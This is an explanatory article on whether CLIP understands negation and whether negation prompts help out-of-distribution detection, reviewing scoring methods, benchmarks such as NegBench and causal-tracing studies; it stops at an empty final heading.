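# Negation Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP

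## How CLIP scores images and how it can reject them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes on a system's list. An image classifier whose list is cat, dog and car will label a photograph of a tiger as one of the three unless an OOD detector rejects it. Images that belong to a listed class are in-distribution (ID).

Many recent detectors build on CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a short text fits an image. Since CLIP accepts any text, an obvious way to reject an image is to check whether "not a photo of a cat" fits it better than "a photo of a cat". A text that contains a word such as "not", "no" or "without" is called a negation prompt. Whether this method works depends on how CLIP computes its scores and how the "not" affects them.

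### Two encoders and one similarity

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries (512 in CLIP-B/16), so one can compare an image with a text directly. CLIP compares them by cosine similarity, which is calculated by scaling both embeddings to length one, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

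Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and computed the cosine similarity between every image and every text. It then adjusted the encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the false ones, which number a little over a billion per batch. This method, called contrastive training, in effect teaches the model to pick the right caption for each image from the 32,768 in the batch, and the right image for each caption.

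To turn cosines into probabilities, CLIP divides them by a temperature τ and then applies softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. A small τ amplifies the differences between cosines. CLIP needs this because its raw cosines vary little. They are typically around 0.3 for a matching image and text and around 0.1 for a mismatch, according to *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). If one text's cosine is 0.1 higher than another's, that text is only about 1.1 times as probable at τ = 1, but about 22,000 times as probable at τ = 0.01. Radford and colleagues learned τ during training, starting from 0.07, and capped 1/τ at 100.

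A trained CLIP model can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. On ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best of the original CLIP models reached 76.2% accuracy this way. Using the template instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates raised it by another 3.5.

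### Why a tiger becomes a cat

For conventional classifiers, OOD usually meant "unlike the training data". That definition is of little use with CLIP, because its 400 million training images very likely include tigers, for example, even if the user wants tigers rejected. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead define an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named, even if CLIP learned about its subject in training.

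The standard baseline is maximum concept matching (MCM), from Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. Write s₁, …, s_K for the cosines between an image and the K class prompts. The score is the largest softmax probability among them:

S = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

The detector accepts the image as ID if S reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. It needs no training and no information about what the unfamiliar images might look like.

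This table shows example cosines for the list cat, dog, car. The values are invented, but they lie in the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Ming and colleagues observed for CLIP.

| Photograph | "cat" | "dog" | "car" | Score at τ = 0.01 | Score at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.99995 | 0.363 |
| Tiger | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.998 | 0.354 |
| Blurred cat | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.993 | 0.351 |

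At τ = 0.01, the lowest temperature CLIP's cap allows, softmax assigns the tiger image a 99.8% probability of being a cat. The probability is high because "cat" matches the image better than "dog" and "car" do. Softmax only compares the listed texts with one another and doesn't check whether any of them is a good description. Subtracting 0.1 from all three of the tiger's cosines would make every text fit worse but leave the score unchanged.

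Ming and colleagues use τ = 1 by default, which brings the scores down to just above their minimum of 1/K, here 0.333. At that setting S is roughly (1/K) × (1 + best cosine − average cosine), so MCM mainly measures how far the best cosine exceeds the average. MCM works because this gap is usually larger for a real cat than for a tiger. But the blurred cat scores below the tiger at both temperatures, so any threshold low enough to accept the blurred cat also accepts the tiger.

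### How researchers count the errors

AUROC, one of the two figures that papers on OOD detection report, is the probability that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random OOD image. Suppose four ID images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three OOD images score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The ID image scores higher in all twelve pairs except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

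FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID images, so a lower value is better. For example, with 20 ID images, the threshold must accept 19. If the detector also accepts 12 out of 50 OOD images at that threshold, the FPR95 is 24%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many unfamiliar images. With ImageNet-1k as the class list and CLIP-B/16 as the backbone (the pretrained model underneath the method), MCM has an average AUROC of 90.77%, but its average FPR95 is 42.74%, so it mistakes more than two in five unfamiliar images for something on the list. Using just the highest cosine, without the softmax, raises the FPR95 to 69.08%. The FPR95 also depends heavily on the length of the list. Ming and colleagues measured 0.33% with ten ImageNet classes instead of a thousand.

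These averages are taken over four sets of OOD images that Huang and Li (2021) assembled for ImageNet-1k in *MOS*, and most detectors in this field are tested on the same four. They took 10,000 images of 110 kinds of plant from iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. They also took 10,000 images from 50 categories in each of SUN and Places, which are collections of scenes. The SUN categories include forest and iceberg. The fourth set is all 5,640 images in Textures, which are close-ups of patterns. Huang and Li picked the categories by hand so that none would overlap with ImageNet's.

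Some commonly used OOD sets contain many objects from ImageNet classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each set and found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. Some of the overlap comes from the categories (Places has hayfields, ImageNet has hay), and some is chance, as when the striped pattern in a Textures image is a zebra. A flawless detector, one that accepted every image with an ImageNet object in it and nothing else, would therefore have an FPR95 of well over 50% on Places, which is worse than MCM's 44.69%. Small differences between methods on Places deserve little trust.

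Miyai and colleagues raise a separate worry that the four sets may be too easy, since plants and landscapes are far in meaning from most of what ImageNet contains. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are cleaner sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected each image for ImageNet objects. ImageNet-OOD, used in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), has 31,807 hand-selected images from 637 classes.

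### Three things that go by the name "negative"

MCM rejects an image only indirectly, when no listed text stands out enough. A negation prompt would make the rejection explicit. Once "cat" has scored highest among the classes, the image would be compared with "this is a cat" and "this is not a cat" to see which fits better. If an image of a tiger has a cosine of 0.27 with the plain text and 0.29 with the negated one, a two-way softmax at τ = 0.01 gives "not a cat" 88%, and the image is rejected. An ordinary cat should match the plain text better, with perhaps 0.30 against 0.28. The advantage is that accepting or rejecting "cat" no longer depends on which other classes are listed.

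The text encoder produces the same embedding for "this is not a cat" regardless of the image. That embedding must be closer than the plain text's embedding to images of tigers, teapots and motorways, but farther from every image of a cat. CLIP's scoring method doesn't guarantee this. To address the problem, *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang et al., 2023) describes a version of CLIP with a second text encoder trained on "no" prompts.

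Other researchers give the text encoder a sequence of trained vectors in place of words. Training adjusts this sequence, called a learned negative prompt, until it matches images that do not belong to a given class. It may serve the same purpose as "not a cat", but people cannot read it, and it may be unrelated to the English word "not".

Negative labels are names of other things, such as "tiger", that compete with the names on the list. They contain no negation. Jiang and colleagues take tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, and keep the 10,000 whose embeddings lie farthest from the ID class names. Their score, NegLabel, is the ID classes' share of the softmax after the negative labels are added. If "tiger" is added to cat, dog and car and has a cosine of 0.31 with the tiger photograph, the share of the three original classes falls from 100% to 1.8%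 at τ = 0.01. Because the selection rule favours words far from the list, "tiger" itself might well be excluded as too close to "cat", and other negative labels would then have to lower the ID share. *NegAS* (2026), a paper on object detection, still uses negative labels, but selects them from candidates that a large language model proposes.

The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction between methods that learn prompts with "no" or "not" logic and methods that search for OOD class names. Some prompts don't fit clearly into either group, such as "an unrelated object", which names no particular thing but doesn't contain "not". *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that add such texts to the list and finds that these detectors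 are highly sensitive to how the prompts are phrased, a concern that also applies to hand-written negation prompts.

### Two meanings of "not"

There are two kinds of negation, and they are easily confused. "This is not a dog" excludes a class, but it doesn't specify what the image shows and is true of nearly every photograph. "A beach with no people" describes a scene and something absent from it. A model can do fairly well on the second text by matching only the beach, whereas the first gives it nothing to match except the dog, which is supposed to be absent.

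An out-of-distribution detector has to rule out every class on its list at once, but most negation benchmarks test whether something is absent from a scene. A model could therefore improve on these benchmarks without becoming a better detector, or vice versa.

The boundary between excluding a class and reporting an object's absence is not sharp. For a photograph of a sofa with a dog asleep on it, "this is not a dog" seems fair if it refers to the main subject, but "a sofa with no dog" is false. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any listed class, even in the background. Under that strict definition, excluding all the classes is equivalent to reporting that all their objects are absent. If dog is a listed class and sofa is not, a detector that classifies only the main subject would reject the photograph, which is an error under this definition.

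A good detection score does not by itself show that CLIP has learned "not". On the usual ImageNet-1k test, NegLabel has an AUROC of 94.21% and an FPR95 of 25.40%, well ahead of MCM, using a longer list of nouns and adjectives. Extra texts that attract unfamiliar images are therefore enough for a large gain. When a detector with a "no" text encoder or learned negative prompts also beats MCM, its training may have taught CLIP how "not" changes the meaning of the words after it. Or it may have produced more embeddings that happen to lie near unfamiliar images, as the embedding of "tiger" does, with the "not" contributing nothing. The AUROC and FPR95 would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

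## Tests of what CLIP does with the word "not"

A direct way to test CLIP on negation is to give an ordinary model one image and two texts and see which text gets the higher softmax probability. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with a few photographs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts* before designing their own detector.

### Hand-written prompts

For a photograph of an elephant, CLIP correctly scored "a photo of an elephant" at 1.00 and "a photo of a dog" at 0.00. But it also scored "not a photo of an elephant" at 1.00 and "not a photo of a dog" at 0.00, even though only the text about the dog is true. For photographs of a cat, a house and a girl, CLIP likewise gave a score of at least 0.94 to the false text, which denied the object in the picture.

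CLIP doesn't simply ignore "not", though. Nie and colleagues also tested pairs of texts that both named the wrong object, then added "not" to the text that CLIP had scored lower.

| Photograph | Winning text | Losing text | Loser's probability | Same text with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a dog nor a cat | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of a cat" | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Cat | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of an elephant" | 0.02 | 0.56 |
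| House | "a photo of a car" | "a photo of a plane" | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Girl | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of a cat" | 0.31 | 0.76 |

One explanation that fits all the results is that "not" raises the cosine slightly whatever noun follows it, while the right noun raises it more. On this reading, CLIP reacts to the word without applying it as negation. These four results alone would suggest that CLIP understands "not", because the text with "not" is true each time and the other text is false, but the elephant result is hard to reconcile with that. If Nie and colleagues used CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, the rise from 0.29 to 0.66 means that "not" raised the cosine by about 0.016, and the other three rises correspond to increases of between 0.02 and 0.04. The false text about the cat won by 0.99 to 0.01, which at that temperature requires a lead of 0.046. When both texts contain "not",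 its small effect cancels out and the noun decides which text wins.

Nie and colleagues also report that "not a photo of a cat" matched a photo of a cat better than it matched a photo of a tiger, which is the opposite of what a detector needs.

They then ran a much larger count on the four usual OOD sets for ImageNet-1k. For every image and every ImageNet class, they compared "a photo of a [class]" with "not a photo of a [class]", and CLIP mostly gave the text with "not" the higher score. Since these images should show none of the classes, "not" is nearly always the right answer. A model that simply added 0.03 to the cosine of any text containing "not" might do equally well, but it might also prefer "not a photo of a cat" for every photograph of a cat. The count includes no ID images, so it cannot rule out that CLIP has a similar bias. It would be better evidence that CLIP handles "not" correctly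 if "a photo of a cat" also usually scored higher on photographs of cats.

The count also tests an easier task than a detector faces, because most of its comparisons pair an image with an unrelated class, such as a forest with "goldfish". A detector would apply the negation prompt only to the class that fits the image best. The count also ignores the size of the margin. A detector could still work if the "not" prompt scored higher on every image, as long as the margin was smaller on ID images, because the threshold can be set at any margin.

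*CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* computed the cosine similarities between all the dog images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and four kinds of text: dog, cat, "no" dog and "no" cat. If CLIP handled "no" correctly, the similarities would be high for the dog and "no" cat texts and low for the other two. With ordinary CLIP, the four distributions overlapped.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even the plain dog and cat texts overlapped, and CLIP can usually tell a dog from a cat. Cosines vary from image to image for reasons that affect all texts alike. One dog image might have a cosine of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.27 with "cat", and a blurrier one 0.26 and 0.23. The cosine with "dog" is 0.03 higher for both images, but the pooled distributions don't show this. The overlap does show that no fixed cutoff on the raw similarity with the "no" dog text would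 work. A test on dog images alone cannot show whether the gap between "dog" and "no dog" differs between dogs and other animals.

### How NegBench works

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, a far larger benchmark with 79,239 examples. The examples come from two collections of photographs (COCO and VOC2007), one of videos, one of chest X-rays, and a set of synthetic images.

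The retrieval test starts with a photograph, its caption, and an object that is absent from the photograph but often appears alongside the things in it. In COCO and VOC2007, such objects were found by counting which ones occur together. The sentence "There is no x in the image" was added before or after the caption, and a language model, LLaMA 3.1, rephrased many of the results in more natural English. One query describes people making pies near a wall of pots and pans, and mentions that there is no fork. The model being tested then ranks all 5,000 COCO images by their cosine similarity with the query. The usual measure, recall@5, is the share of queries for which the original photograph ranks in the top five.

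Each four-way question pairs one image with four descriptions, only one of which is true. A description can be affirmative ("This image includes A"), negative ("This image does not include B") or both ("This image includes A but not B"). The wrong descriptions either include an absent object or exclude a present one. The model's answer is the description with the highest cosine similarity to the image, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

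The synthetic images come in pairs that should differ by a single object. LLaMA 3.1 generated a background and a companion for each object, such as a cactus for an armadillo. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made one picture with both objects and another without the companion, and an object detector checked the results. In retrieval, a model must distinguish the picture with the cactus from the one without it. In the sample questions for these images, the options are both objects, only one, only the other, or neither. Every option names the same two objects, so a model cannot find the answer by checking which nouns match the image.

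### Retrieval and the excluded object

Adding the negated clause made retrieval on COCO worse for every ordinary model that Alhamoud and colleagues tested. Recall@5 for OpenAI's CLIP fell 6.8 points, from 54.8% to 48.0%. CLIP models trained on the public datasets DataComp and LAION-400M lost 7.6 and 7.7 points, respectively. The losses on the synthetic pairs were larger.

The drop in recall on COCO mainly measures how much the added negated clause misleads the model. A model that ignored the clause would show no drop, so a small drop is little evidence that the model understands "no". *SpaceVLM* (2025), which proposes a way to improve CLIP's handling of negation, accordingly treats recall on the original captions as a rough upper limit for recall on the negated ones.

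*Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism. In a gallery of 5,000 assorted photographs, few images match the rest of the query and also contain the excluded object, so a model can do well by ignoring the exclusion. The paper's own benchmark, COCO-Confusion, removes this shortcut. For "a car is present but no traffic light", every image in the gallery has a car, and the model has to rank those without a traffic light above those with one. For this query, the top five images chosen by one version of SigLIP 2, a recent CLIP-like model from Google, all contained a traffic light.

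Another problem is that NegBench counts only one photograph as correct for each retrieval query, even though many photographs in COCO would fit a query for, say, an empty kitchen with no person in sight. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) therefore rescored the top-ranked images. They used Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, to check first whether each image fitted the scene in the query and then whether it contained the excluded object.

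CLIP's first choice was the labelled photograph for 24% of queries. According to the smaller of two judge models, the first choice fitted the scene for 46.7% of queries, and both fitted the scene and lacked the excluded object for 39.4%. With the larger judge, the figures were 47.2% and 40.3%. Most failures therefore came from finding the wrong scene, and in only about 7 queries in 100 did the photograph fit the scene but contain the excluded object. These scores don't show that CLIP used the "no", because most photographs lack the excluded object, such as a fork, anyway. To know whether the negated clause helped, hurt or did nothing, one would need the same scores for queries without it.

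The effect of "no" is hard to isolate in long captions because they contain so much else to match. Sammani and colleagues also wrote 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier, and used CLIP to search 25,000 COCO images. The top-ranked image satisfied the whole query 45% to 47% of the time, depending on the judge.

### Why 3% is worse than ignorance

The four-way questions give the clearest evidence of a problem. Among models that Alhamoud and colleagues had not trained further themselves, the best score was 39%, by OpenAI's CLIP on COCO. Most scores were near the 25% expected from guessing, including those of two models that other researchers had fine-tuned partly to handle negation.

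CLIP did not choose at random, although its total score was near the 25% expected from guessing. On VOC2007, it answered correctly on 82% of the questions whose true option was affirmative, but on only 3% of those whose true option was a negation. If a third of the 5,032 questions are of the negated kind, random guessing would almost always score between 22% and 28% on them, so a score of 3% shows that CLIP systematically favors wrong options on these questions.

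A sample question from VOC2007 shows what that reason could be. The photograph contains a motorbike but no person. The options, in shortened form, are these:

| Option | True? | Named objects that are in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No person | Yes | None |
| A person but no motorbike | No | Motorbike |
| A person | No | None |
| No motorbike | No | Motorbike |

A model that matched only the nouns would choose "no motorbike", because the image shows a motorbike but not the person named in the true option. Noun matching favors the false option whenever a true negation competes with a false one, because only the false one names something in the image.

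Noun matching also fails on mixed descriptions. For a COCO photograph of a person without a fork, the true option is "a person but no fork", but noun matching favors "no person" because it names the person and doesn't mention a fork. Noun matching often works on affirmative questions, where the true option names only things in the picture. It can therefore produce both the 82% and the 3%.

Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency to treat a negated caption as if it affirmed the object it names "affirmation bias". The term is slightly confusing, since the bias leads models to pick negated captions too often, such as picking "no motorbike" because they treat it as "motorbike".

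The totals depend on the mix of questions for the same reason. In two thirds of the questions, no affirmative option is true. The same CLIP model would score 82% on VOC2007 if every question had an affirmative answer and 3% if every question had a negated one. Neither total would measure how much negation CLIP understands. The scores for each kind of question are more informative, and so are the balanced questions about synthetic images, where matching nouns doesn't help CLIP choose the right answer.

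The published scores on those balanced questions are hard to interpret, however. An appendix to the NegBench paper reports 18.24% for OpenAI's CLIP and 44.60% for the LAION-400M model. The higher score is well above chance, but a model that always chose "both objects are present" would be right about half the time if the questions cover both images in each pair. The same appendix lists OpenAI's CLIP at 16.27% on COCO, against 39% in the main text, without explaining the difference. Both figures are poor, so they still support the finding of a serious weakness, but differences of a few points between models on this benchmark deserve little trust.

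### Larger and newer models

Alhamoud and colleagues tested CLIP models with image encoders of 86, 307 and 632 million parameters, and concluded that size did not help on the four-way questions. Two more recent designs, SigLIP and AIMV2, did not help either. SigLIP is trained to classify each pairing of image and caption separately as a match or not, whereas CLIP is trained to pick the right caption from all those in a batch. AIMV2 starts from an image encoder that was trained differently.

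Kim and colleagues repeated the four-way questions in 2026 with a wider range of models, including SigLIP 2. None had additional training on negation. The CLIP models in the table were trained on LAION-2B, another public collection, so their scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. EVA-02 is another CLIP-like model.

| Model | Recall@5, ordinary captions | Recall@5, negated captions | Four-way, COCO | Four-way, VOC2007 |
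|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.3% | 57.9% | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 70.8% | 64.1% | 25.4% | 25.3% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 73.2% | 66.8% | 30.2% | 31.9% |
| EVA-02 ViT-L/14 | 70.9% | 65.5% | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.3% | 65.0% | 28.8% | 31.1% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 73.2% | 64.8% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 77.1% | 71.0% | 25.2% | 24.1% |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 78.0% | 71.5% | 23.9% | 23.8% |

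Ordinary retrieval improves by nearly 13 points from the top of the table to the bottom, but the four-way scores stay close to 25%. The largest SigLIP 2 model finds the right photograph most often but has the lowest score on both sets of questions. It loses 6.5 points from the negated clause, about as much as OpenAI's much older CLIP.

The largest CLIP model does somewhat better than the two smaller ones. The appendix to NegBench shows a similar pattern on COCO, with scores of 24.26%, 22.44% and 32.14% from smallest to largest, so the claim that size makes no difference may be a little too strong. But a model seven times as large gains only 6 to 8 points and still handles negation poorly, and larger SigLIP 2 models do slightly worse than smaller ones.

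Results on COCO-Confusion are similar. The benchmark uses mean average precision, which is higher when the correct images rank nearer the top. All eight models in the table score between 61% and 64% when the query names one object to include and one to exclude, with no advantage for the newer models. A random ranking would score roughly the share of correct images in the gallery, which can vary between queries, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging any one of them.

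The weakness therefore persists in SigLIP 2. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of MetaCLIP 2, Meta's multilingual successor to its earlier CLIP models, or of contrastive models that use a large language model as their text encoder. Testing models with such an encoder would be especially interesting, because language models learn from a lot of text that contains negation.

LLaVA provides some indirect evidence. It combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model that reads the question and writes an answer. Alhamoud and colleagues found that LLaVA did much better than CLIP on the four-way questions about photographs and synthetic images, so CLIP's image encoder evidently preserves enough information for another system to answer many of them. But LLaVA writes text instead of producing an embedding for each caption, so it cannot simply replace the text encoder in a CLIP-based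 detector, and its success doesn't show that a contrastive model with a better text encoder would also succeed.

### From missing objects to excluded classes

The chest X-ray test in NegBench is the part closest to a detector's task. In the control version, a model chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and the same sentence about another condition, so it can use the names of the conditions to choose. In the negation version, it chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Only the negation distinguishes these sentences, as with "a cat" and "not a cat". Accuracy was lower on the negation version than on the control by 15.8 points for BioMedCLIP, a biomedical version of CLIP, and by 33.2 points for CONCH, a similar model for pathology.

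These results make hand-written negation prompts look unpromising for OOD detection, but they come from specialised models and test whether a medical finding is present, not whether an image belongs to a class. Most of NegBench resembles OOD detection even less. Its absent objects are ones that could plausibly appear alongside those in the image, such as a fork near a person, whereas the hard cases for a detector are lookalikes, such as a tiger when the class is cat.

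*Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) separates two tasks that a detector has to combine. The first is to recognise that a text is false when it negates an object in the image, and the second is to recognise that it is true when it negates an object that could plausibly be there but isn't. "Not a cat" should score low on an image of a cat, which is the first task, and high on an image of a tiger, which is close to the second. A model that scored all negated texts high, or all of them low, would get only one of these images right.

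The four-way questions also compare different texts on the same image, while a detector has to compare different images using the same texts. NegRefCOCOg, a test used in *Know "No" Better* (2025), is closer to detection because it gives the model one negated text and two images, and the model must pick the image that fits. But picking the better of two images is easier than setting one threshold for thousands of images.

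A negation prompt could still be useful in a detector even if CLIP failed all these tests. Suppose that a typical cat image has a cosine of 0.30 with "a cat" and 0.28 with "not a cat", and a typical tiger image has 0.27 and 0.26. This model has a clear affirmation bias, because "a cat" scores higher on both images and "not a cat" fits the cat better than the tiger. But "a cat" scores higher by 0.02 on the cat and by 0.01 on the tiger, so a threshold of 0.015 on the difference would accept the cat and reject the tiger.

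The "not" would contribute nothing to this separation, because it has only weakened the match with "cat", and a threshold on the plain cosine would separate the two images just as well. Testing whether "not" contributes anything would require measuring the AUROC of the difference on ID and OOD images and comparing it with the AUROC of the plain text alone. Neither NegBench nor Nie and colleagues' tests of hand-written prompts includes that comparison.

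## Why CLIP handles negation poorly

Researchers have looked for the cause in CLIP's training captions, its text encoder, and the geometry of the space where it compares images with texts. These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different remedies.

### Negation in the training captions

OpenAI has never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train the original CLIP, so anyone counting negations has to use the public datasets on which other groups trained their own CLIP models. For *Know "No" Better*, Park and colleagues did so in three of these datasets.

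| Collection | Captions | Captions with negation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 414 million | 2.91 million | 0.70% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.38 billion | 10.4 million | 0.75% |
| LAION-2B | 2.08 billion | 19.3 million | 0.93% |

They report counting "no", "not" and "without" in the two larger collections, and presumably used the same words for LAION-400M. This count misses "never" and "an empty street" but may include "No. 5", so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

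Negation in a caption often has nothing to do with what is missing from the picture. Park and colleagues give four examples from LAION-400M. One is about a rib recipe that the cook will not fail with, and another is about changing a car battery without losing settings. Nobody could learn what "not" or "without" means from these pictures. But four chosen examples can't show how many of the 2.91 million captions are useful for learning negation, so that number remains unknown.

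The mismatch between negation words and pictures is probably a bigger problem for CLIP than the rarity of negation. The word "armadillo" usually comes with a picture of an armadillo, whereas "not" can come with a picture of anything. Rarity alone is a weak explanation because CLIP recognises most of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even though most of their names must be rarer than negation. If each name appeared in 0.7% of captions, the average LAION-400M caption would contain seven of them in about nine words, which is clearly not the case.

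### Why the nouns are usually enough

The contrastive loss also does little to teach CLIP the meaning of "no", even when a caption correctly describes its picture. Suppose a photograph of an empty beach has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its caption, "a beach with no people", and 0.10 with each of the other 32,767 captions in the batch. At τ = 0.01, the wrong captions together get less than 0.01% of the probability. CLIP can achieve this by matching "beach" alone, and the loss is then almost zero, so the example provides very little further training signal.

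The "no" matters only if the batch also contains a caption such as "a beach with people". If that caption has a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the image of the empty beach, the correct caption's probability falls to 73%, and training will push the two captions apart. Such similar captions must be uncommon, because at a rate of 0.7%, a batch contains about 230 captions with any negation, and most of them probably have no counterpart in the batch that differs only in the negation.

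Captions that only exclude something are an even worse case. Kang, Song and colleagues ran into this problem when they wrote negated captions to train their own model (*Is CLIP ideal?*, 2025). "An image without a turtle" is true of nearly every image in a batch, but the contrastive loss counts it as a match for only one. Training therefore lowers the caption's similarity to tens of thousands of images that it describes correctly. The researchers avoided this by also naming something present in each negated caption, as in "a dog but not a cat".

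This matters for OOD detection because "not a cat" is a text that only excludes, and ordinary contrastive training penalises the correct meaning of such a text. However, this argument follows from the form of the loss, and the caption counts don't test it. A direct test would train two models on the same captions but put contrasting captions into the same batch for only one of them.

### Following "no" through the text encoder

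Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, found that CLIP's text encoder doesn't discard the word "no", even if CLIP had little reason to learn it. They used the existence task from VALSE, a benchmark of linguistic skills. Each item has a photograph and two sentences that differ only in "no", such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes", and the model has to pick the true one. CLIP was right on 68.6% of the items, where guessing would give 50%.

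CLIP's text encoder splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker at the end. Each token starts as a vector, and 12 layers update these vectors in turn. Within each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones. The encoder computes the sentence's embedding from the end marker's final vector.

The method, causal tracing, comes from research on language models. For a photograph of giraffes it works like this:

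1. Run the encoder on "There are no giraffes" and store the vector at every layer and position.
2. Run it on "There are some giraffes". The added "some" gives both sentences the same number of tokens.
3. During this second run, replace the vector at one layer and position with the stored one from the negated sentence, and let the remaining layers continue as normal.
4. Measure how much of the original difference in score this single replacement reproduces.

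Suppose the photograph scores 25 with "some giraffes" and 22 with "no giraffes", a difference of 3. A replacement that lowers the score from 25 to 23.2 reproduces 1.8 of the 3 points, or 60%. A value of 100% would mean this one vector carries the whole effect of the "no". Quantmeyer and colleagues repeated the procedure for every layer and position and averaged the results over the items that CLIP had got right by a clear margin.

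Up to layer 3, nearly all of the effect was at the word "no". In layer 4, it fell sharply there and shifted to the last two positions, the full stop and the end marker. These two shared the effect through layer 7, and no single position reproduced more than 60% of it. From layer 8 on, the effect was concentrated at the end marker.

The path had to start at "no" because the sentences differ only there before the first layer, so replacing that vector must reproduce the whole difference. It had to finish at the end marker because only that marker's vector is used after the last layer. The experiment adds that the information moves out of "no" in layer 4 and passes through the full stop on its way to the end marker.

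The attention heads fit this account. For each head, Quantmeyer and colleagues compared the attention that later tokens gave to "no" with the attention they gave to "some" in the same position. Only 8% of heads showed a difference above 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of these were in the early layers. The most selective was head 2 of layer 4, which moves information from "no" to the full stop. On 554 sentences from CANNOT, a text-only collection of negated sentences, the selective heads were again mostly in layers 1 to 4, although the most selective was in layer 2.

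These heads attended to "no" just as much on the items CLIP got wrong as on those it got right. For each head, the correlation between its attention to "no" and CLIP's margin was 0.2 or lower. So CLIP's errors on this task don't seem to come from a lack of attention to the word.

Causal tracing can't show where CLIP's failures on negation come from, because it measures how much of a correct preference one vector reproduces, and in those cases CLIP has no correct preference. Only 153 of the 490 items were clear successes. In 295 items, the two sentences' scores differed by no more than 1, which is a cosine difference of 0.01 if the scores use CLIP's usual scale.

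VALSE partly measures how well CLIP recognizes small objects, since accuracy rose to 85% when Quantmeyer and colleagues kept only the photographs in which the named object filled at least a tenth of the picture. Longer sentences also tended to get lower margins, because a single "no" changes their embeddings less. Both correlations were modest (0.32 for object size, and −0.22 between the margin and the similarity of the two sentences when the negated one was false). The sentences all follow the pattern "There are no giraffes", so the results may not apply to "not a giraffe", which denies membership in a class.

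### A signal too weak to change the ranking

Adding "no" to a text changes its CLIP embedding, but not enough to reverse how images rank against it. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, ranked COCO photographs by their cosine similarity with texts such as "a dog" and "no dog". For the plain text, a random photograph with the object scored higher than a random one without it 88% of the time. The negated text should reverse this order, but it produced nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order). With "no dog", photographs without a dog scored above those with one only 11.2% of the time.

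They then subtracted the plain text's embedding from the negated text's to isolate what the negation adds. The differences pointed in similar directions for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. Sammani and colleagues also report a common direction for negation. Ranking the photographs by this difference alone gave the right order 70% of the time, so the negation does move the embedding the right way. But the rest of the embedding still points towards "dog" and outweighs the difference. When Alshehri and colleagues amplified the part of the embedding that doesn't lie along "dog", the figure for negated texts rose from about 12% to about 66% without any training.

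The same method failed for texts of the form "neither a cat nor a dog". The part that should represent the exclusion pointed the wrong way and gave the right order only 17% of the time. For a detector, a separate negation prompt for each class therefore looks more promising than one prompt that excludes all classes.

### Does cosine similarity leave room for "not"?

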